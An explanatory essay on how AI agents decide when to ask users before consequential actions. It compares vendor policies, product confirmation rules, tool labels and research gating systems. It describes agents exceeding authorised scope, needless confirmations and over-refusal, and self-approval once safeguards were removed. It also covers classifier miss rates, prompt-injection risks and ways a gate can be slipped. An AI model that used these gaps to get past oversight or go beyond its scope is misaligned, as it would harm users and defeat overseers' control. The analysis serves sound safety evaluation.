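In the earlier example of a question asked at midnight, the wait was nearly the only drawback of asking. If the agent can do other useful parts of the task during those hours, it loses little time, and asking becomes worthwhile at much lower stakes. If it can make the next step reversible, it may not need to ask at all.

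Anthropic favours firm rules when errors would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, when a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation (Askell and Carlsmith). Permanent deletion can meet all three conditions, particularly if the agent has been reading emails from strangers. A developer could therefore accept Anthropic's general argument for judgement and still require confirmation before every permanent deletion.

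### A deletion while the user is asleep

Suppose a user asks an agent to move a company's customer records from an old database to a new one on the same server, then goes to bed. The disk fills up after the agent has copied half the records. It can continue only by deleting the originals of those records.

Under the October 2025 Model Spec, the agent should first establish whether the user agreed to deletions. If the agreed scope included deleting old records along the way, the agent may proceed, but it should first take precautions such as checking the new copies and making a backup elsewhere. If the scope ruled out deletions, the agent must stop and ask, even if the delay is inconvenient. If the shutdown timer runs out before the user wakes up, the agent must stop its other work as well.

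The case is difficult if the user said only "move the records". Moving something normally removes it from the old place, so the user may have implicitly agreed to the deletion. But they may have expected to check the new database first. OpenAI tells agents to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding when the user's goals are unclear, which favours leaving the old records alone. That instruction doesn't specify how clear an implicit agreement has to be before the agent can rely on it.

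Anthropic's approach starts from the consequences. The agent should send the user a question and look for useful work in the meantime, such as testing the records it has already copied. It might also free the space without destroying anything by compressing the old records or moving them to another disk. If none of this is possible, the special caution about destructive actions favours waiting until morning.

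The two approaches can lead to different decisions if the agent has checked every copied record and also has a complete backup. A mistaken deletion would do little damage, and a night's delay might harm the company far more. Claude could reasonably conclude that the deletion no longer counts as destructive and continue. An agent following the Model Spec could continue only if the deletion was within its scope, because a good outcome for the user doesn't justify going outside that scope.

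OpenAI's rule gives the user more certainty about what they will find in the morning and protects them if the agent is wrong about the backup, but it leaves the job unfinished when the agent is right. Anthropic's approach avoids some of those delays but relies on the agent's estimate of the stakes when an error could be permanent. The user can get a better result under either approach by deciding before going to bed whether the agent may delete the old records, and on what conditions.

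### How well models comply

Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. Anthropic warns in the constitution that training is difficult and Claude may fall short. It promises to use its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models, to be open about any differences between Claude's behavior and the constitution. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged when it released the October 2026 edition that its current models did not yet fully reflect it.

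OpenAI has also published an evaluation of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but it left out agentic settings, so its scores are weak evidence about whether an agent will respect a spending limit or back up a database before deleting it. Good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to work with tools, where the models in DelegationBench asked less often.

A convincing test would give agents real tools in a copied environment and count how often they exceeded their scope, skipped a precaution or asked needlessly. It would also need tasks in which breaking the rule helps the agent finish, since staying within budget when flights are cheap doesn't show that an agent would do so when they cost $4,100.

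## Which actions products stop for

Companies that sell agents turn principles like these into narrower product rules, and most products combine several kinds. An agent may have to ask before certain types of action, work on sensitive sites only while the user watches, or refuse some tasks. The user or an administrator may also approve a whole site or session in advance.

### Asking at the last step

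In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company chose which actions Operator should ask about. OpenAI separated tasks, such as buying a pair of shoes, from the actions that make them up, such as searching, opening the checkout page and completing the purchase. It graded both by how much they could harm the user or other people and by how easily the result could be reversed. Operator could search for shoes and open the checkout page without asking, but it had to ask before completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

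*OpenAI Operator System Prompt*, a copy of the agent's instructions that OpenAI has not confirmed, has a longer list that includes editing data, making appointments, managing accounts and moving files. According to this copy, Operator should ask just before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart.

Asking this late reduces the number of prompts and gives the user something finished to check. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator drafts an email requesting a password reset and then asks whether to send it. But an intermediate step can also do harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the example of an agent that types personal information into an online form when the user did not expect to share it. Some forms send text to the site as it is typed, so a prompt before "Submit" would come too late.

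OpenAI also tested Operator without any safeguards on 100 everyday requests, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong person, a wrong item in a food order, and three errors in actions few people would think to list as dangerous: a medication reminder with the wrong date and two cases in which the agent removed email labels in bulk.

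In July 2025, ChatGPT agent replaced Operator's narrow browser tool with a system that could also do research and run code. OpenAI's public descriptions of when the agent asks for confirmation are fairly loose. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* refers to "actions of consequence", and *ChatGPT agent*, the help page current in September 2026, refers to "high-impact actions". Willison quotes a help page for the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, which says only that the agent is trained to ask before "many important actions". A user can't tell from these phrases whether the agent would ask before accepting an invitation or changing a delivery address.

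The AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the agent can ask for feedback and, in some cases, carry on if the user doesn't provide it. It lists checking out a shopping cart as a step that does need the user.

Some designers vary the strength of the prompt. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), AWS's guidance for people who design AI assistants, recommends a simple approval for low-risk changes, such as adding a tag to a server, and an additional confirmation for permanent ones, such as deleting a storage container. The additional confirmation gives users a reason to slow down, unless they already have approval fatigue. The guidance also recommends that the prompt name the exact resource and state whether the user can reverse the change, and that the assistant explain how to do the job by hand if the user refuses.

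### From OpenAI's list to the customer's

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into its computer-use models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that, since March of that year, OpenAI has instead trained the model to follow a written policy that it receives with each task. Part of this policy is OpenAI's own, covering high-risk actions, and developers can supply another part. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, this lets developers suit different levels of risk tolerance.

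OpenAI can correct a written policy much faster than it can retrain a model. However, two products that use the same model may now stop for different actions, so users can no longer predict this from the model's name. OpenAI also said the new method would let users make the policy stricter for themselves, but it did not offer that setting at launch.

Business customers have since gained more control. OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* reports that access was off by default for enterprises. Their administrators can limit which websites and desktop programs it may use, restrict uploads and downloads, and decide when a person must confirm a consequential action. As a result, the person who sets the confirmation threshold is often not the one who answers the prompts.

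### Making the user watch

A list of actions can't cover everything that might go wrong in an inbox, so Operator had a watch mode for certain sites, including email services. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused until they came back. ChatGPT agent turned on a similar mode when it used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and kept it on for the rest of the task. In Atlas, the agent pauses on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user is watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

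Users who watch an agent work can catch errors that would never produce a prompt, such as the bulk removal of labels. Watching also takes more of the user's time than the other safeguards. Answering a prompt takes a few seconds, but someone who has to watch an agent sort 600 messages saves little time by delegating the job. OpenAI's software can detect that a user has switched to another page, but if the user keeps the page open and looks at their phone, it may count them as watching until it registers them as inactive.

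### Refusing the task

OpenAI judged that asking for confirmation was not enough for some tasks, so it intended Operator to refuse them. These were buying or selling stocks, carrying out banking transactions and making certain high-stakes decisions. *Introducing Operator* gives deciding on a job application as an example of such a decision. On a set of artificial test cases, Operator refused 94% of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.

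ChatGPT agent was also instructed to refuse transfers between financial accounts, but it did so in only 89% of OpenAI's tests, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. In the other 11%, the agent may still have asked for confirmation, so those tests did not necessarily end in an unapproved transfer.

A refusal protects even a user who approves everything, but whether Operator refuses depends on how OpenAI has classified the task. If Hallam Print's £1,840 invoice has to be paid by bank transfer, Operator should refuse. If the supplier accepts cards online, paying looks like an ordinary purchase and Operator should only ask for confirmation. The user could lose the same amount either way, though a card payment may be easier to dispute.

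When a site needs a password or payment details, Operator hands the browser to the user instead of asking for approval or refusing. OpenAI says it doesn't collect or take screenshots of what the user types. In Atlas, the agent can't access saved passwords or autofill data. The agent therefore can't pay at an unfamiliar shop until the user enters a card number. If the shop already stores the user's card, however, a single click may complete the order, and the confirmation prompt is the only check left.

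### Permission for a site or a session

Anthropic released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, as a limited preview in August 2025. Users could grant or withdraw its permissions for each website. Anthropic had Claude ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, and blocked it from whole categories of sites, including financial services.

Permission for a site is easy to understand, but it covers very different actions. On a webmail site, for example, an agent can archive, delete and send messages, which is presumably why Anthropic kept separate prompts for some actions. Anthropic's coding agent offers another kind of advance permission, called Plan Mode, in which Claude shows the user everything it intends to do and the user can edit and approve the whole plan before it starts. Anthropic finds that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. But as with OpenAI's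 London trip, a plan can't include details the agent hasn't discovered yet.

Google's agent in the Chrome browser also mixes these designs. As Google described it in December 2025, the agent had to ask before visiting sensitive sites such as banks, signing in with a saved password, making a payment or sending a message. Google added posting on social media to its examples in January 2026.

Google also sells the underlying ability to developers, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists transactions on behalf of the user among the model's intended uses. The model can mark a proposed step, such as a purchase, as needing confirmation, but the developer's program has to show the prompt and wait for the answer. Microsoft 365 Copilot also leaves part of the decision to developers. When a plug-in connects Copilot to an outside service, Copilot asks by default every time before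 a call that changes something, while the user can choose "always allow" for calls that only read. The plug-in's developer can change how Copilot treats a particular call.

A user can also limit an agent by withholding access. Atlas has a logged-out mode in which the agent doesn't use existing cookies, so it can compare prices but can't order from the user's account. For organisations, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a setting that tightly restricts how ChatGPT interacts with outside systems. Administrators choose which apps remain available. These limits hold even if the model fails to recognise a risky action.

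### How often OpenAI's agents ask

OpenAI has published confirmation rates for its agents, starting with Operator. The main measure is recall, the share of actions needing confirmation that the agent asked about first. The original test had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and Operator's average recall was 92%. If that average weights every task equally, Operator went ahead without asking in about 49 tasks.

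OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's model in May with one based on o3, a stronger reasoning model, and recall on the same test rose to 94%. The new version asked before every financial transaction in the test. Two months later, OpenAI also reported ChatGPT agent's recall for three kinds of critical action: changing permissions (on a shared document, for example), sending high-stakes messages and completing financial transactions.

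| Model | Date | Actions in general | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | | |
| Operator with o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

ChatGPT agent also asked before 100% of changes to permissions. The last three rows come from a new version of the test, so they aren't comparable with the first three. The figures for the two newest models are from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

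Small differences in this table mean little. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent, it also reported 90.8% and 92.1% for the two versions of Operator, both slightly below their original scores. OpenAI thinks ChatGPT agent's score of 91% understates how often it asked, because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. A perfect score in one category doesn't prove that an agent always asks. If OpenAI had spread its 607 original tasks evenly, each category would have had about 30, and an agent could pass all 30 even if it failed to ask almost 10% of the time.

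Still, general recall has stayed between 91% and 94% across new models released over a year and a half. The agents ask more reliably before payments and important messages than before other risky actions, as they should.

### What the rates leave out

Judging whether an agent asks well requires knowing how many of its confirmation requests were needless as well as its recall, since an agent that asked before every click would have a recall of 100%. OpenAI doesn't report needless requests for computer use, though it has reported both missed and needless refusals. In one test, the o3 version of Operator wrongly refused 13% of harmless requests, down from 30% for its predecessor. OpenAI also tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where it groups the behaviour with kinds of deception, but people answering questions in a chat are in a different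 position from people supervising a browser.

The rates also measure only how well the agent decides when to ask, not how well users catch unwanted actions when asked. Suppose that 1% of payments are unwanted, that the agent asks before 98% of all payments, and that users catch 60% of the unwanted ones they see. If the agent's failures to ask are independent of whether a payment is unwanted, about one payment in 5,000 is unwanted and goes through without a prompt, while about one in 255 is unwanted and goes through because the user approves it. At these rates, improving recall from 98% to 100% would prevent far fewer unwanted payments than getting users to read prompts more carefully.

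This affects OpenAI's claim that confirmations in Operator reduced the risk from model mistakes by approximately 90%. That figure is close to the 92% recall, as one would expect if users caught nearly every mistake they saw. If users caught 60% of those mistakes, the reduction would be about 55%. At the inattentive user's rate of 13.6%, it would be about 13%.

Recall also doesn't cover damage that the agent doesn't know it is doing, since an agent that overwrites a file by accident has no reason to ask first. In a separate OpenAI test, an agent must finish a task without overwriting changes that the testers have placed in its way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, but only 0.44 for both avoiding them and completing the task correctly.

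OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports significantly fewer unauthorised transactions, data losses and similar actions with Astra than with Sol, but gives no confirmation rate for Astra. Tenten, a secondary source, puts unintended behaviour in OpenAI's computer-use test at 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. If those figures are right, Sol did something unintended in more than a fifth of one test, even though it asked before 98% of payments in another. OpenAI also warns developers that Astra is more likely to ask questions and may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

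### Paying within a limit

A prompt at checkout requires the user to be available when the agent is ready to pay. This defeats the purpose of some requests, such as buying concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The alternative is to agree on a spending limit beforehand, like the $4,000 budget in the Model Spec, and let the agent pay without asking if it stays within that limit.

In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a proposed standard for recording such agreements. Its mandates are cryptographically signed records that let a shop or bank check who agreed to the terms and whether anyone has altered them.

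When the user is present, the shop signs the contents and price of the cart, and the user then signs the same cart to approve it. The user still gets a prompt at checkout, but the signatures are proof of exactly what they approved. When the user will be absent, they sign an intent mandate in advance that describes what they want and the conditions for buying it. The agent can complete the purchase once it finds a matching offer. The payment network receives another mandate showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

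Suppose a user signs a mandate for "running shoes, size 42, under $120, by Friday". The agent might buy trail shoes for $118 when the user runs on roads, or counterfeits for $60. Both purchases are within the mandate, and in a dispute the signature would support the seller of the trail shoes. The signature proves that the user agreed to the conditions, but the conditions may not have captured what the user wanted.

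The first version of the protocol has optional fields for the permitted sellers and the exact products. Filling them in would prevent both mistakes, but the user would have to do most of the shopping first. The mandate can also require that the purchase be refundable or that the user confirm the finished cart, and it has an expiry time.

The refund condition may be more useful than the price limit. A non-refundable $100 purchase is above the careful user's $56 threshold from the earlier example, even if that user has set a limit of $120. Suppose instead that the shop accepts returns, a return costs the user $10 in effort and postage, and the user notices the mistake in time 95% of the time. The stakes then fall to $14.50, and a prompt is no longer worthwhile.

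Spending limits should also cover total spending. An agent with a limit of $120 per purchase could buy ten unwanted pairs for $1,180 without exceeding it. A monthly limit would cap the loss, and a bank or card company could enforce it whatever the model did. It would not prevent the first wrong purchase, or catch a changed bank account like the one in OpenAI's invoice example.

### Products compared

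The table gives the published rules for six common actions as of the dates shown. A blank means the rules don't specifically mention that action, but the agent may still ask under a more general rule.

| Product | Purchase | Email | Deletion | Public post | Login | Change of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Asks | Asks; user must watch | Asks | | User takes over | |
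| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Asks | Asks; user must watch in the visual browser | | | | Asks |
| Atlas agent mode (October 2025) | | | | | No access to saved passwords | |
| GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's policy (July 2026) | Asks | Asks if high-stakes | | | | |
| Claude in Chrome (August 2025) | Asks | | | Asks | | |
| Gemini computer-use tool (October 2025) | Developer's program must ask | | | | | |
| Google's Chrome agent (December 2025 to January 2026) | Asks | Asks | | Asks | Asks before using a saved password | |
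| Microsoft 365 Copilot plug-ins (2025) | Asks by default | Asks by default | Asks by default | Asks by default | | Asks by default |

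## How software sorts actions before they run

A rule such as "ask before any purchase" works only if software can recognise a purchase before it happens. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common arrangement in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows those it knows to be safe and sends the rest to a person. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions and that fine ones are hard to maintain. Methods for sorting actions range from putting a few labels on each tool to having a second language model read the whole session.

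### Labels on tools

An official blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, explains the simplest method, which is to label each tool. A program called a server offers tools, such as one for searching mail and one for sending it. The user's application, called the client, passes the agent's calls to those tools. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to give each tool four yes-or-no labels.

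| Label | Meaning | Assumed if missing | What the client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the prompt |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Show a warning |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool reaches outside people or systems | Yes | Check what comes back for hostile content |

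The protocol's designers call these labels hints because nothing guarantees that they are true. Someone could write a tool that deletes the user's files and label it read-only. The designers require clients to distrust the labels unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during its design how a client could use a label that it can't trust. The designers left each client to decide how much to rely on the labels. Most clients trust any server that the user has installed.

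Even when labels are honest, a client can ask too often or too rarely. Many servers don't label their tools, and a client that assumes the worst about unlabeled tools will ask before every call, even a search. Clients vary in how strictly they do this. The distinction between destroying and adding also suits files better than messages or money. An email or a payment arguably only adds something, so a client that asks only about destructive tools might allow both without asking. No label covers reversibility, so a server's author may mark moving a message to the trash and deleting it permanently as equally destructive.

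A label also describes a tool on its own. A mail search is fairly harmless until the agent can also read text from strangers and send messages, because a stranger can then instruct the agent to find private mail and send it out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. GitHub and OpenAI staff have drafted extra labels for trust and sensitivity, which could help a client spot such combinations. Once a tool has brought in untrusted text, the client could require more approvals for the rest of the session. The Model Context Protocol post still advises developers to use network controls or sandboxes, which isolate the agent from other systems, wherever they need a guarantee.

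### A model for the doubtful cases

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Microsoft agent that sorts actions using developer labels and a language model. The developer labels each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The user has to approve actions labelled "always", such as uploading a file, while those labelled "never", such as scrolling, run at once. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because it can open a menu or place an order.

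For a "maybe" action, the system gives a language model the proposed action and the session history and asks whether the action needs a person's approval. The model must consider whether the action could affect safety, privacy or other people, and whether it would be hard to undo. It answers yes or no, and is instructed to answer yes when unsure.

This approach uses context that a fixed label lacks, and it avoids consulting a model about every scroll. But if the developer wrongly marks an action "never", the model can't correct the mistake. The model's instructions are also unclear in places. They require approval for code that creates files the user hasn't approved, but list creating files among the actions that need no approval. The session history could also mislead the model if it contains a hostile web page or the agent's own justification for the action.

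In a 12-person study with tasks such as ordering a pizza, six participants saw no need to approve adding an item to the cart. Operator was meant to avoid this prompt by asking only at checkout. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and two preferred more prompts than were strictly necessary. Four wanted an option besides approving or rejecting the action.

Mozannar and colleagues also tried 24 attacks on the agent, and none succeeded. Even if these attacks were a random sample of real ones, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%. The test is also weak evidence about the guard. In more than half the cases, the agent proposed a new plan and waited for approval, which is a separate safeguard. In another case, it printed the machine's environment variables as asked, and leaked no keys only because its sandbox contained none.

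When the researchers turned off the safeguards, they got the agent to steal private keys and to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. The safeguards as a whole therefore matter, but the researchers didn't report how often the guard alone missed a needed prompt or raised a needless one.

### A map of how to undo each action

Software can look for the steps that would undo an action instead of asking a model whether the action seems reversible. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) had a person write down in advance how each tool's effects could be undone. Each entry includes a weight w between 0 and 1 for that person's confidence in it. The examples below apply *POLAR*'s five categories to the inbox.

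| How the action can be undone | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool exactly reverses it | Archiving a message | w |
| It can be undone while some condition holds | Moving a message to the trash, until the trash empties | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool partly makes up for it | A payment that the supplier will refund, minus a fee | w × (1 − loss) |
| It uses up something that nobody can restore | Permanent deletion | 0 |
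| It affects the outside world | A sent email | 0 |

Before the agent changes anything, POLAR checks the current data and tries to build a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed calls. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the calls if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. Suppose the author is 90% confident in a supplier's refund and counts the fee as a loss of 0.1. The payment scores 0.81 and goes ahead. With a loss of 0.2, it scores 0.72 and POLAR blocks it. If the agent proposes an email along with the refundable payment, the score is 0.

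The researchers tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Each model attempted 50 tasks three times in each setting. On the airline tasks, POLAR raised the average reward of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two strongest models did worse, and one of them, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. The largest drop was on the shop tasks, where gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR raised the reward in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

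In the shop, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may well have wanted. Its score measures whether someone could undo an action, not whether the user asked for it, so it can block an irreversible action that the user clearly requested. In the rule p × d × L > c, POLAR estimates part of L and leaves out p.

A further test casts doubt on whether the map caused the improvement. Kang and colleagues reran the airline tasks with one model and allowed only exact reversals. The airline map has none, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full map. A cruder gate that blocked everything might have helped just as much. They also compared POLAR with a language model that judged each call. POLAR did better with all six models on the airline tasks but worse in ten of the 12 other comparisons, often by small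 margins.

The rewards also don't measure prevented harm. Nobody checked which of the 1,745 blocked decisions were dangerous, and POLAR never tested its undo sequences by running them. The map can be wrong too. If it lists cancelling as a way to reverse a calendar invitation but omits that the guests will have seen it, POLAR may approve sending the invitation.

Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks for confirmation instead of blocking. Before asking, it searches the user's last three messages for signs of consent, such as the words "ok" and "please". A user who wrote "Please pay the outstanding invoice" would not be asked to confirm the payment, however large. The researchers withheld this version's results because their records conflicted.

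### A second model that reads the session

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, which replaces most permission prompts with a decision by a separate classifier model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. In the first, the agent freely uses tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and runs commands that the user's settings always allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these settings, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands through unchecked. In the second tier, the agent edits files inside the project folder, where the user can review the edits with version control. The third tier covers all other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, which go to the classifier.

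The classifier is a language model with more than 20 default rules for blocking actions, such as those that cause irreversible loss or send internal data outside. It must judge a command by its effect rather than its wording, so the agent can't hide a deletion inside a script. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local copies.

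The classifier works in two stages. The first gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before making the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved the action. It also removes tool results because attackers can plant instructions in them. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to hijack the agent.

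In Anthropic's tests of other combinations, including the removed material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. But with the chosen design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

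A blocked action usually doesn't produce a prompt. The agent responds as it would to a user's refusal, by trying another approach or asking the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval, or stops if it is running without a user.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

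| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might have treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

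The low false-alarm rate gives almost no information about these misses. Suppose 100,000 actions reach the classifier and one in 1,000 is dangerous. At Anthropic's rates, the classifier blocks 83 of the 100 dangerous actions, lets 17 through, and also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. It is right 99.6% of the time, but a classifier that never blocked anything would be right 99.9% of the time and miss all 100 dangerous actions. Only about one block in six would stop something dangerous, so a user who reviewed the blocks might conclude that the classifier was too strict.

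Under the same assumptions, the second stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms but lets through about ten more dangerous actions. If a false alarm costs 50 cents, the second stage is worthwhile only if those extra misses cost less than about $390 each on average. A false alarm often costs less than 50 cents, because the agent can usually find another way without involving the user, and the $390 limit would then be lower. A team that runs agents on a valuable database might therefore prefer the stricter first stage. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes by hand.

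Repeated attempts can also raise the risk. If an agent tried three dangerous actions, each with an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, which should make repeated attempts less likely but can't rule them out. Harmless work should rarely trigger the limit of 20 blocks, because reaching it would take about 5,000 classified actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

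The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, about nine of which were misses. If the cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 30%. The interval for the false-alarm rate, which comes from 10,000 calls, is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. But the 52 cases were not random. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

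Later tests produced lower miss rates, but on different kinds of action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in one study auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%, while human reviewers missed far more. The larger sample narrows the confidence interval to about 9% to 13%, if the commands varied enough to count as separate cases. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to catch than one the user's words seem to permit, so this result doesn't replace the 17%.

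Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave auto mode's classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and what state it was in. Such facts can determine whether a command is routine or destructive. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% across two sets. The improvement extended to the set Anthropic had never received, where auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

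Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 planted instructions, each tried ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI's similar Auto-review mode for Codex reduced successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 5.8%, and OpenAI has since released a new version that might do better.

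*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the state-changing actions in the test, or 36.8%, were edits inside the project folder, which never reach the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them. Agents often made these edits when the command they would normally have used was unavailable. Because Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests, their miss rate shouldn't be taken as the rate in everyday use. It also predates Anthropic's changes to the classifier.

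More people now depend on these decisions. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### The inbox and the invoice again

None of these developers tested the request to "clear out my inbox and pay the outstanding invoice", so the table shows what would probably happen based on their rules. For the labels, it assumes a server that labels its tools truthfully and a client that asks only about destructive tools. For POLAR, it assumes the version that blocks.

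| Step | Labels on tools | Magentic-UI | POLAR | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 600 messages | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs after a check |
| Archive the newsletters | Runs | Runs after a check | Runs | Runs after a check |
| Delete old messages permanently | Asks | Asks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Reply to Hallam Print | Runs | Asks | Blocks | Probably blocks |
| Pay Hallam Print £1,840 | Runs | Asks | Blocks unless the map includes a good enough refund | Probably runs |

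The methods differ most on the reply and the payment. The labels allow both because neither destroys anything, while POLAR blocks both because it can't undo them. Auto mode treats them differently because the user asked for the payment but not the reply.

Relying on the request creates a problem if a fraudster sent the invoice. Auto mode's classifier never receives the invoice, so it can't compare the account number with the one Hallam Print normally uses. The scan for planted instructions may not help either, since an invoice can contain a false account number without any unusual instructions. The payment matches what the user asked for and would probably go through. Magentic-UI would ask the user first, but the user would still have to notice the wrong account number.

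## Why stakes are hard to judge in advance

The command to delete a folder is the same whether or not someone copied the folder the night before. If a separate copy exists, restoring the folder takes a few minutes. If the only copy was inside the folder, the deletion is final. Software that checks only the command must rate both deletions the same, so it gets one of them wrong. For example, Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a language model that had to classify a tool call as reversible or not in one word. The model received only the type of business, the tool's name and its arguments, which are not enough to tell the two deletions apart.

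*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. There must be a full record of that state, whoever made the change must be able to write the old state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. If only an administrator can restore the backup and she is on holiday, a deletion is irreversible for the time being.

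### The same action with different results

Waghmare and Sufi tested how well common ways of undoing an action work. In one experiment, they typed a draft into a web page, closed the tab without saving and then reopened it. Text in a simple text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. When the page saved the draft locally after every keystroke, the draft came back in all three. The browsers differed in their settings and in how the researchers controlled them, so the results don't show that Safari itself is worse. But an agent that closes a tab may lose nothing or an hour of the user's writing, depending on how the page was built.

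Undoing an action can also do damage. In another experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work. A method that merged the two versions kept the colleague's change, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a similar case, an agent created a database table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed the new row.

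These cases show that an action can become harder to reverse after the agent has finished, even if the agent does nothing more. The researchers chose the cases to test particular claims about recovery, so we can't tell from them how often an undo fails in practice.

### What the agent doesn't know

An agent may not know which system it is working on. Suppose a developer asks it to empty a database called "bookings-test". The name suggests that nobody needs the data, but the company moved its live website to that database during an outage in March and never moved it back. The agent could check for open connections. Hundreds would be a clear warning, but finding none at three in the morning would be little evidence that the database is unused.

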